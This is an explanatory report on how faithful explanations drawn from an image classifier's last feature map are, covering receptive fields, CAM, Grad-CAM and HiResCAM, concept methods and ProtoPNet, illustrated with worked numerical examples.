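# Explanations from an image classifier's last feature map: how faithful they are and what lower layers add

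## How an image classifier decides, and where its explanations are taken from

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Training on labelled pictures sets their millions of constants, called weights. Nobody can tell from the weights why a picture received its label, so researchers in a field called explainable AI build methods that identify the pixels, textures or object parts behind a score. Many of these methods use information from only one place, near the end of the network. Wang, Wang and Chiu (2024), in *MCPNet*, argued that one place is not enough.

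### One picture through a ResNet50

Studies in this literature often use ResNet50. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced its family of networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained them on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer performs a convolution, sliding 64 small filters over this square. Each filter covers a window of 7 by 7 pixels, multiplies the values inside by its weights and adds the products to get one number, then moves two pixels and does the same again. This produces a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 numbers at each. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which reduces the grid to 56 by 56.

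Such a grid is called a feature map. It is the output of one layer and holds a list of numbers at every position, one for each channel. Four blocks of convolutions follow. Block 1 keeps the 56 by 56 grid and ends with 256 channels, and each later block halves the side of the grid and doubles the number of channels. Together, the blocks contain 16 units of three convolutions each. A shortcut adds each unit's input to its output, so the unit only has to learn a correction. These 48 convolutions, the first convolution and one final layer make up the 50 layers in the network's name.

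Block 4 ends in a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels. This is the last feature map. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, which leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers, and a linear layer turns that list into scores. If z stands for the list, the score of class c is

score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c),

where w(c) is a list of 2,048 weights for that class, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b(c) is a constant. The raw score is the logit. A last function, the softmax, converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that sum to one.

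The last feature map divides the network into two parts. The layers before it form the encoder, which turns the picture into the map. The averaging and the linear layer after it form the head. In a ResNet50, 49 of the 50 layers with weights are in the encoder and one is in the head.

### What the layers respond to

Each number in a feature map depends on a patch of the picture called its receptive field, which is larger in later maps. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width. The width starts at 1 pixel, and each layer adds (filter width − 1) × (the product of all earlier layers' step sizes). In ResNet50, the first convolution has filters seven pixels wide, so the width becomes 1 + 6 = 7 pixels. The pooling step is three positions wide on a grid with steps of two pixels, so it adds 2 × 2 = 4. Block 1 has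 three layers with filters of width three on a grid with steps of four pixels. Each adds 2 × 4 = 8, which brings the width to 35 pixels.

| End of | Grid | Channels | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 56 × 56 | 256 | 35 |
| Block 2 | 28 × 28 | 512 | 99 |
| Block 3 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 291 |
| Block 4 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 483 |

By the end of block 3, the receptive field is wider than the picture. Its exact width depends on the implementation. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives 427 pixels for the full ResNet50 in torchvision, a widely used software library. In that version, the first width-three filter of each block after the first works on the finer grid of the previous block.

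These widths are upper limits, and pixels near the centre of the field have much more influence than pixels at its edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that this influence follows a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* measured the spread of that curve for torchvision's ResNet50 at about 65 pixels across and 62 down. So a position in the last feature map can in principle depend on the whole picture, but it depends mostly on one region.

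*Size Matters* (2021) points out that the receptive field limits the size of the pattern a layer can detect. A channel at the end of block 1 has a receptive field of 35 pixels, so it can detect an edge or a patch of colour, but not a dog that fills the frame. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) ran 113,305 pictures through a ResNet50 and recorded which ones activated each channel most. They then used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, to choose the word that best described those pictures from a list of 20,000 common English words. Colour words were most prominent at the start of the network, textures and materials in the middle, and objects towards the end.

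Other methods give much the same order. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the channel labels for ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained ResNet50, include relatively more colours and textures in the lower layers and more animals and objects in the higher ones. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) synthesises the pattern that excites a channel most. Early channels produce edges and fine gradients, middle ones produce honeycombs, grids and spirals, and late ones produce fur, eyes and flower-like shapes.

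"Low-level", "mid-level" and "high-level" are rough names for these three ranges, and they describe a tendency. Dorszewski and colleagues counted only the channels whose label fitted better than the average for their layer, which left fewer than half of those in the last block (893 of 2,048). The receptive field can't be the whole cause of the progression, because they found a similar one in vision transformers, networks in which even the first layer can combine information from the entire picture.

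### Heatmaps, concepts and prototypes

An explanation of a single decision usually takes one of three forms. The oldest is the heatmap, a copy of the picture in which the pixels that mattered are bright. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the usual method, which is to compute how much the logit changes when each pixel is changed slightly. For a photograph of a cat, the ears may be bright. Some heatmaps trace the score back only as far as the last feature map. They weight its positions and stretch its 7 by 7 grid over the picture. Both kinds show where the important region is, but the viewer has to guess whether the shape of the ears, their colour or the texture of the fur mattered.

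A concept is a pattern inside the network that researchers use as a unit of explanation, usually a direction in a layer's feature space. Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, a method for finding such directions. An analyst who suspects that stripes matter for the class "zebra" collects pictures of striped things (about 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures, then records the activations both sets produce at a chosen layer. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the stripe concept. For each zebra picture, the analyst then checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. The concept's score is the share of pictures for which it would. Since even a random set of pictures yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and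 keep only concepts whose scores stay consistent.

Later methods do not need the analyst's pictures. CRAFT, for instance, collects feature-map values from many pictures of one class. It then finds recurring patterns in them using non-negative matrix factorisation, which splits a table of numbers into a few additive components. People name each component after looking at the picture regions where it is strong.

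The third form, the prototype, is a stored vector that the network compares with parts of a new picture. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, ProtoPNet learns a set number of prototypes for each class, measures how strongly a picture matches each one, and adds up the matches in a final layer. Its explanation for a bird might be that one region closely resembles the stored head pattern of a particular species.

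Explanations also differ, independently of their form, in whether they are added after training or built into the model. TCAV is post-hoc, meaning that it analyses a network already trained without regard to explanation. ProtoPNet is inherently interpretable, because it computes the class from the same match scores it shows the user. A concept bottleneck model is also inherently interpretable. It first estimates whether concepts chosen in advance by people, such as "red wing" or "curved beak", are present, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Kim and colleagues saw a practical trade-off, since adopting an inherently interpretable model is burdensome for anyone who already has a good network in use.

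### The claim that the last feature map is not enough

Wang and colleagues object to something that many methods on both sides of this divide have in common. Whether post-hoc or built in, they write, the explanations are typically limited to high-level meanings from the last feature map, and so they reveal only part of how the model decides. Explanations without insight into the low-level and mid-level stages are, in their words, "neither fully faithful nor useful". Their own classifier, MCPNet, bases its decisions on prototypes from four depths of the network. They set it against four established lines of work:

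| Method | Type | Levels, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet and its successors | Inherently interpretable | Single |
| Concept bottleneck models | Inherently interpretable | Single |
| TCAV | Post-hoc | Single |
| CRAFT | Post-hoc | Single |
| MCPNet | Inherently interpretable | Multiple |

The label "single" fits the first two rows better than the next two. Each run of TCAV describes a single layer, but the analyst can pick any layer, and Kim and colleagues applied it to all the layers of GoogLeNet and to a selection of layers in another network. CRAFT is harder still to classify because it uses features from lower layers to break an ambiguous concept into sub-concepts, as Wang and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. The table is therefore best read as a description of how people usually use these tools.

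It has held up as a description of practice. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) extract concepts with a method that preserves the network's predictions, and they apply it to the penultimate layer, which feeds the linear layer. They say in a footnote that any intermediate layer would do, but they chose this one to match earlier work and to get concepts at the level of whole classes. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) built a benchmark for methods that discover concepts automatically. They also work at the end of the network, on the averaged features, and cite prior work as precedent.

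Some evidence suggests that the end of the network is a sensible place to look for concepts that people can name. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares the concepts of a concept bottleneck model with units from sparse autoencoders trained on each of the four blocks of a ResNet50. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a layer's output through a few active units at a time. Units from block 4, the last block, predicted the concepts best, both on ImageNet and on a collection of bird photographs. This result indicates which block best matches human concepts, but not how much of the decision is formed in the earlier blocks.

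### Faithfulness and scope

"Not fully faithful" can mean that an explanation is wrong, or that it is right about only part of the network. To separate these faults, this report uses "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation describes the computation it is about, and "scope" for how much of the computation from pixels to score it describes.

The literature mostly uses "faithful" loosely. According to a review of earlier definitions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most authors either define faithfulness informally, as a match with the model's actual reasoning, or equate it with the result of a particular test. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another sense of the word for models that insert a layer of named concepts into an already trained network. In this sense, a concept score is faithful if it recovers the intended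 concept, so that the score for "red wing" tracks red wings. A model can classify well even if its concept scores don't meet this requirement.

Researchers repeatedly use two kinds of test for faithfulness in the main sense. In concept deletion, the tester removes concepts from the network's internal representation in the order of importance the explanation gives them, and measures how fast the score or the accuracy falls. Bhusal and colleagues use this test and treat a steep fall as a sign of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja prefer to use a surrogate, a simple rule that rebuilds the model's output from the explanation alone. The closer the rebuilt output is to the real one, the more faithful the explanation.

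Their definition also shows where scope drops out. In its general form it compares the network's output for a picture with the surrogate's output for the same picture. The concept methods all start from the features that the encoder delivers, so Kumar and Ahuja simplify the comparison to

distance between head(z) and surrogate(explanation of z),

where z is again the list of 2,048 averages. The encoder no longer appears on either side. An explanation could get a perfect result on this measure and contain nothing about the 49 layers that produced z.

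An example from Bhusal and colleagues concerns only faithfulness. For pictures that a smaller relative of ResNet50 classified as rabbits, CRAFT ranked the animal's head as the most important concept, while FACE ranked its body fur first. Both methods used the same late layer, so they have the same scope and disagree only about what the network's classification head relies on. Bhusal and colleagues side with fur because FACE does better on their deletion tests. Neither ranking shows which edges, colours or textures led the encoder to register fur.

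Conversely, an explanation can have a wide scope without being very faithful. A heatmap that traces the logit back to the pixels covers every layer. But Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which networks with randomised weights produced heatmaps similar to those of trained ones, and a heatmap that hardly changes when the weights do can reveal little about the computation.

The sentence by Wang and colleagues therefore contains three claims, each of which may be true or false independently of the others. The first concerns whether a last-layer explanation is right about the head, which is the part it describes. Surrogates and deletion tests provide evidence on this to the extent that the tests are sound. The second concerns how much the explanation leaves out. It omits the encoder by construction, but how much is lost depends on how much of the earlier processing someone could still recover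 from the last feature map. The third concerns whether the missing part helps anyone, which depends on who is using the explanation and why. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras may need nothing below the stripe concept, while an engineer whose classifier fails under yellow light may well want to see the colour channels in block 1.

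## What can be derived: the last feature map settles the score but not how it was computed

Part of this dispute can be settled without experiments. When a network ends with averaging and one linear layer, as ResNet50 does, we can derive from those two steps what an explanation from the last feature map can contain and what it must leave out.

### Splitting the score among positions

Let h(r) be the list of channel values at position r of the last feature map. The list z that enters the linear layer is the average of all the h(r). It makes no difference whether the network averages first and then multiplies by the class weights, or the other way round, so

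score(c) = w(c) · z + b(c) = average over r of [w(c) · h(r)] + b(c).

Each position therefore has a score of its own, w(c) · h(r), and the logit is the average of these position scores plus the constant. Take a map with four positions and two channels, class weights of 1.5 and −1, and a constant of zero:

| Position | Channel values | Channel 1 × 1.5 | Channel 2 × −1 | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
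| 1 | (2, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Average | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Both routes give a logit of 1.0. Position 1 contributes most, and position 2 lowers the logit. For a ResNet50, the same table would have 49 rows and 2,048 channel columns, or about 100,000 entries. Together they would account for the whole logit apart from the constant.

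The position scores, laid over the picture, form the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They add up the positions instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale, and set the constant to zero because it hardly affects classification. Each class has its own weights, so one picture has a different map for every class. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" was bright on the round upper part and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part. Several well-known networks of the time ended in more than one fully connected layer, so their scores do not split into position scores. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with averaging and a single linear layer, then trained the networks further. In most cases this lowered classification performance by 1 to 2%.

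An exact split does not require the averaging. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proves that one exists for any convolutional network ending in one linear layer, even if that layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position. Grad-CAM, a popular relative of CAM, produces the same map as CAM in a network like ResNet50, but it is not guaranteed to give an exact split in general.

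The displayed heatmap is less exact than the position scores. Software commonly sets negative values to zero before display, which in the example would change the −1 to 0 and raise the average score from 1.0 to 1.25. Stretching the grid also assigns each position of a ResNet50 a square of only 32 by 32 pixels, which is smaller than the position's receptive field. Zhou and colleagues justify the stretching by citing earlier studies that led them to expect each channel to respond to some visual pattern inside its receptive field. This expectation is reasonable, but it does not follow from the algebra.

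The logit can be split by concept just as it can by position. Suppose a method rewrites z as a mixture of concept vectors, u(1)v(1) + u(2)v(2) + …, where each u is the strength of a concept in this picture. Concept i then contributes u(i) × (w(c) · v(i)) to the logit, and deleting it lowers the logit by exactly that amount. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) prove that ranking concepts by this contribution gives the best possible result on concept deletion, and that four common importance measures achieve it. They also compared the four blocks of a ResNet50 on ten ImageNet classes and found that importance estimates became more accurate towards the end of the network, on deletion and on two related tests.

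This is a strong published case for explaining classifiers at the last layer, but the proof covers only the score of the rebuilt features. Those features are a rough match for the originals. Non-negative matrix factorisation had a relative error of 0.57 on ResNet50, where zero would be perfect. A linear head also makes importance easy to calculate, which is a good practical reason to work at the last layer but is not evidence about where in the network the decision forms.

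### Class weights as prototypes

The same change of order also means that an ordinary convolutional classifier can be read as a self-explainable model. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) defines such a model as an encoder, a comparison of its features with a set of prototypes, and a simple rule that turns the comparisons into class scores. The paper proves that an ordinary convolutional classifier fits this definition without retraining. Its prototypes are the class weights w(c), one per class, the comparison is the dot product, and the simple rule is the average over positions.

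A standard ResNet50 therefore meets the same formal definition of inherent interpretability as a ProtoPNet, even though researchers routinely call ResNet50 a black box. This probably reflects how loose the definition is more than how interpretable ResNet50 is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) had warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other.

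Boubekki and Clemmensen do not think the class weights make good prototypes. They trained a ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of object (STL10) and bird species (CUB-200). For each class they measured the cosine of the angle between its weights and the features of its pictures. The averages were 0.48, 0.46 and 0.51, or angles of about 60 degrees. With pictures of other classes the cosines were close to zero, which means the angles were close to 90 degrees.

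They attribute this to training, which rewards weights for separating the classes, not for resembling the data. In the worked example, the weights (1.5, −1) and the averaged features (1, 0.5) give a positive logit even though their cosine is only 0.50. Channel values in the last map of a ResNet are never negative, so weights with negative entries cannot point in the same direction as any picture's features.

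An earlier finding seems to contradict these cosines. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three types of network on seven datasets, including MNIST and STL10. Late in training, the weights of each class converged to the average features of that class, up to scale. But Papyan and colleagues first subtract the average over all classes, a step that Boubekki and Clemmensen do not describe. This probably explains much of the difference, because the features of different classes have much in common. In Boubekki and Clemmensen's measurements, the centre of one class had an average cosine of 0.32 to 0.47 with the pictures of other classes. If so, the class weights describe how a class differs from the average picture, and a user who read the sparrow weights as a description of a typical sparrow would be misled.

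Boubekki and Clemmensen also tried replacing the weights with cluster centres computed from each class's features. With one centre per class, the cosines rose to between 0.79 and 0.93. With five, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. But this creates a new classifier, which picks the class of the nearest centre. Even at equal accuracy, it may misclassify different pictures than the original, so its explanations don't necessarily describe the original. A high cosine is also not enough to make a good prototype, since ProtoPNet's prototypes had cosines of at least 0.92 with pictures of the wrong classes too.

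### The argument for stopping at the last map

The head receives only the last feature map, so a change in an earlier layer that leaves that map the same also leaves the score the same. In probability terms, the last map screens off the earlier layers, which means that once the map is known, they add no information about the score. This also holds for a ResNet, because its shortcuts all end at or before the last map. It fails only for classifiers like MCPNet, where earlier maps are also direct inputs to the decision and can change it while the last map stays fixed. An explanation of MCPNet from its last map alone would omit those inputs.

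In an ordinary classifier, the earlier layers are therefore not additional causes of the score. For example, an explanation might attribute 0.8 of a dog's logit to a fur concept that depends on block 2 channels responding to brown streaks. Giving the streaks a separate share would count the same 0.8 twice, because they contribute to it by helping to produce the fur concept.

This is a sound argument against simply adding up importance across layers, but it isn't specific to the last map. The complete map at the end of block 3 also determines the score, and so do the pixels. The last map is special only because the computation after it is simple enough to interpret.

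Leaving something out counts against a last-layer explanation only if what it leaves out matters. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that anyone can give a complete account of a network by revealing all its operations and parameters. For a ResNet50, that account would be millions of numbers long and would help nobody.

### Two encoders, one map

For example, suppose the training pictures for a class "ball" all show red balls, and no other class has pictures containing anything red or round. Two networks with identical heads learn the task. Channel 1 responds to redness in encoder A and to roundness in encoder B. Given a picture of a red ball, both encoders produce the four-position map from the table above.

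Everything an analyst can compute from that map is then the same for both networks. The position scores, the CAM and the concept contributions are identical, and every surrogate or deletion test on the map has the same result. Now someone paints the ball blue. In network A, channel 1 drops to zero at all four positions. If channel 2 stays as it was, the position scores become 0, −1, −1 and 0, and the logit falls to −0.5. In network B nothing changes. A red cube has the opposite effect:

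| Picture | Logit, encoder A (redness) | Logit, encoder B (roundness) |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blue ball | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Red cube | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The screening-off argument still holds here, because the last map determines the score for every picture. But the map of the red ball doesn't show which network will fail on the blue ball. An analyst who names channel 1 from the pictures that activate it will see red balls in both networks and may well name both channels "red ball", which is wrong for both.

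Real networks come close to this situation. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. When tested on drawings that mixed the cues, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another, networks of three types followed colour almost every time. Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on all the combinations, labelled by a less favoured cue such as shape. These networks learned to use that cue, and they also classify the original drawings correctly. The two kinds of network give the original drawings the same labels but do not necessarily produce the same last feature maps, so the match with the thought experiment is imperfect.

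Neural collapse makes the match closer. Besides the convergence of weights and class averages, Papyan and colleagues found that the averaged features of all training pictures in a class shrink towards a single point, and that the points for different classes settle into one symmetrical arrangement. If this process ran to completion, two networks trained on the same classes would arrange their training pictures identically, apart from rotation and scale, whichever cues their encoders used. The averaged features would then record only the class, not how the encoder recognised it. Actual networks only approach this limit, and the finding concerns training pictures, so how much trace of earlier processing remains in a given network has to be measured.

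### Changing the picture instead

The blue ball revealed the difference between the encoders without anyone looking inside either network. Reading the lower layers is therefore one of several ways to find out what a score depends on, and editing the input often takes less work. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which examines explanations that language models give of their own answers, proposes a demanding standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An explanation of the red ball's score fails this test if it doesn't help predict the score for the blue ball. One based on a few well-chosen edits may pass without mentioning any layer.

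The most basic difficulty with changing inputs is that someone has to think of the right change. In a second experiment, Scimeca and colleagues used photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks were fully accurate on pictures where the three cues agreed, but none of the cues was enough to explain that accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used a further cue that nobody had labelled. A test that varies only age, gender and ethnicity could not identify such a cue.

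An edit may also remove more than the tester intends. To test whether networks rely more on shape or on texture, researchers blur pictures to weaken texture, distort them to weaken shape, and compare the losses in accuracy. One such study concluded that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the two edits may destroy different amounts of useful information. They estimated this damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image features and compared blurring and distortion at equal damage. All five convolutional networks they tested then lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. However, Jiang, Luo and colleagues also distorted shape differently from the earlier study, and their measure of damage is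 itself a choice, so the question may still be open.

Two networks can even give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that each draw the same picture of a skull by computing a colour for every pair of coordinates. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from standard training. Their outputs match for every input, but their inner units look completely different. In the evolved network, units correspond to tidy components of the skull, while the trained network spreads the same components over disconnected fragments. These are toy networks that draw a single image, and an image classifier has far too many possible inputs for anyone to establish such a match.

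Inspecting the lower layers is not decisive either. Encoder B may well contain channels in block 1 that respond to red, because early layers generally respond to colours, but finding them would not show that the ball's score depends on redness. Jiang and colleagues, citing earlier studies, make a similar point about shape, which intermediate layers can encode even when it does not determine the output. An analyst who reads a lower layer must also show that what it encodes reaches the last map and affects the score.

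### Unfaithful, or limited in scope?

The two arguments concern different questions. The first is what the head added up to get this score, which can be worked out from the last map, exactly if the head is linear. The second is which properties of the picture produced the values in that map, and therefore what the network will do with the next picture. Lower layers and edited pictures give evidence about this second question. Whether an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful depends on how faithfulness is defined, and the published definitions differ.

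Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness strictly. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, and matching outputs are not enough. A last-layer explanation has no steps to compare with the first 49 layers of a ResNet50, so by this standard it is correct to call it "not fully faithful". A later paper that Ayonrinde co-authored, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), is more lenient. It accepts that explanations are partial in practice and requires only that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it does explain. The exact decomposition of a linear head easily meets this requirement.

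*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions, which are changes that a tester makes to the model's input or internal state. The decomposition perfectly predicts the effects of changes to the last map, but predicts nothing about the effects of changing the ball's colour. In the worked example, setting position 1 to zero lowers the logit by 0.75, as predicted. The paper also requires training to have prepared the model for the altered states. Ordinary training does not deliberately present the head with maps in which some positions have been set to zero, so by this standard even deletion at the last layer is open to question.

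The literature distinguishes incorrect explanations from incomplete ones, though the terms vary. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of 361 papers, uses "correctness" for telling nothing but the truth about a model and "completeness" for telling the whole truth. It divides completeness into output-completeness, which is agreement with the model's predictions, and reasoning-completeness, which is how much of the internal process the explanation describes. *Explaining Explanations* instead uses "completeness" for accuracy of description. In the survey's terms, the decomposition of a linear head is correct and output-complete, but its reasoning-completeness is low.

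Wang and colleagues also object to low reasoning-completeness. At a linear head, the position scores and concept contributions themselves are more accurately criticized as "limited in scope."

But people usually receive the numbers with a concept name, such as "red", or as a heatmap over the photograph. Both imply things about the picture that the last map alone cannot support. If the network uses encoder B and the explanation attributes the score to redness, the explanation is false even though every number in it is right, and "not fully faithful" is a fair description of it.

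## Controlled experiments on where last-layer explanations point

A bright patch on a photograph implies that the network used the pixels under it, but nobody can check this just by looking. Draelos and Carin point out that a network may recognise trains by their tracks, in which case a correct heatmap would be bright on the tracks, even if that looks odd. Researchers therefore construct cases in which they know the answer. They cut a region off from the score, or change pixels in a chosen place, and check where the explanation points.

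### How Grad-CAM and HiResCAM place their heat

CAM works only for networks that end in averaging and one linear layer. Grad-CAM extends the idea to any head. It computes the gradient, which is how much the logit would change if each number in the feature map rose slightly, and averages it over all positions to get one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds up the channels at each position, sets negative sums to zero and stretches the result over the picture. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement, skips the averaging and multiplies each number in the map by its own gradient.

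The averaging does harm when the head treats positions differently. Suppose a map has one channel and four positions, and the head has a separate weight for each position:

| Position | Channel value | Head weight | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The logit is 4, and all of it comes from position 1. The average gradient is 1, so the Grad-CAM map equals the channel and is brightest at position 4, which has no influence on the logit.

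Draelos and Carin measured this error on everyday photographs. They used variants of two standard networks, ResNet34 and DenseNet121, that end in one linear layer without averaging. Across networks and classes, the mean distance between Grad-CAM's map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because in such a network its map and the true contributions are the same quantity.

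The less accurate maps also looked better. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, rounder and more focused on the named object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or the body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. A doctor could conclude from the Grad-CAM map that the network had learned to look for lung abnormalities outside the lungs.

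### A network with no access to the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested these methods on networks that cannot use part of their input. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network that has one convolution, a pooling step and one linear layer with a separate weight for every position. All the weights are random, except that those connected to the lower half of the map are zero. The theorem gives a lower bound on the average Grad-CAM value at any position:

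expected heat ≥ K × (V − 20)/√V × ‖m‖.

Here V is the number of filters, ‖m‖ measures the brightness of the patch of pixels under that position, and K is a positive constant that depends on the grid sizes and the spread of the random weights. With more than 20 filters, the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that cannot affect the score.

The theorem shows that Grad-CAM's formula does not keep heat out of a region the head ignores, but it does not show how much heat a trained network would put there. The average heat at a masked position is positive only because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Before that step, the heat is as likely to be negative as positive, because the random weights are.

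To find out, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a modified VGG16 on ImageNet. VGG16 is an older convolutional network with three dense layers after its last feature map, and a dense layer has a separate weight for every number it receives. They removed the last pooling step, which left a map of 14 by 14 positions, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows of that map to the first dense layer. The top five rows have receptive fields that reach well down the picture, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24%, cannot affect the score. The masked network classified 66.5% of validation pictures correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

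Each test picture had one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the masked strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 by joining the top of one photograph to the bottom of another, and 100 more with an image generator. The table gives the average share of each heatmap's norm that fell in the strip.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
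| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the norm of the strip divided by the norm of the whole map, not the strip's share of total brightness. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. A uniformly bright map would score 49%, because the strip covers 24% of the map and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. EigenCAM therefore did no better than a map with no information about location. A map that scores 22.7%, Grad-CAM's average, has only about 5% of its squared brightness in the strip. This error is modest, and the pictures were designed to cause it. But the correct value is zero, and a viewer cannot tell which part of the heat is false.

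Because the head ignores nine of the map's 14 rows, HiResCAM assigns them zero and leaves everything from pixel row 89 downwards dark, which is 61% of the picture. But pixels between rows 89 and 170 can still influence the score through the receptive fields of the upper positions, so the dark area includes 37% of the picture that the network can use. HiResCAM correctly identifies the positions in the last map that the head ignores, and it misleads only when someone stretches those positions over the photograph.

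### Which heads are exposed

Grad-CAM errs only when the head weights the same channel differently at different positions. VGG16's head does this, as does the head of any network that feeds its last map into dense layers without averaging first. In a ResNet50, every position of a channel has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the same exact map as CAM. The masked strip also cannot be built into a ResNet50's head, because a zero weight would remove the channel everywhere. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify the single linear layer in their theorem by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But ResNet averages before that layer, so the theorem does not apply to it, and they leave ResNet-like networks to future work.

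The guarantee covers only the last map. Grad-CAM also works at earlier layers, where the grid is finer and the heatmap sharper, but all the later convolutions then lie between the map and the score, and a channel's gradient generally varies across positions. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that guaranteed a correct, class-specific map at an arbitrary layer. An analyst who computes the heatmap at block 2 to get more detail therefore loses the exactness available at the last layer.

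### How ProtoPNet arrives at a score and a box

Prototype networks should be less prone to such errors, because their explanations use the same units that produce the score. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design with ProtoPNet, which was trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Its encoder turns a picture into a 7 by 7 map with 128 to 512 channels. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list with one number per channel.

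For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to the numbers at each of the 49 positions and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the value finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps the highest of the 49 similarities and discards the other 48. A last linear layer multiplies each prototype's best similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the logits. The weights start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species, and a later stage of training adjusts them.

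In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 to a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. The formula gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. With the starting weights, these two prototypes add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the logit for the clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the logit for Brewer's sparrow.

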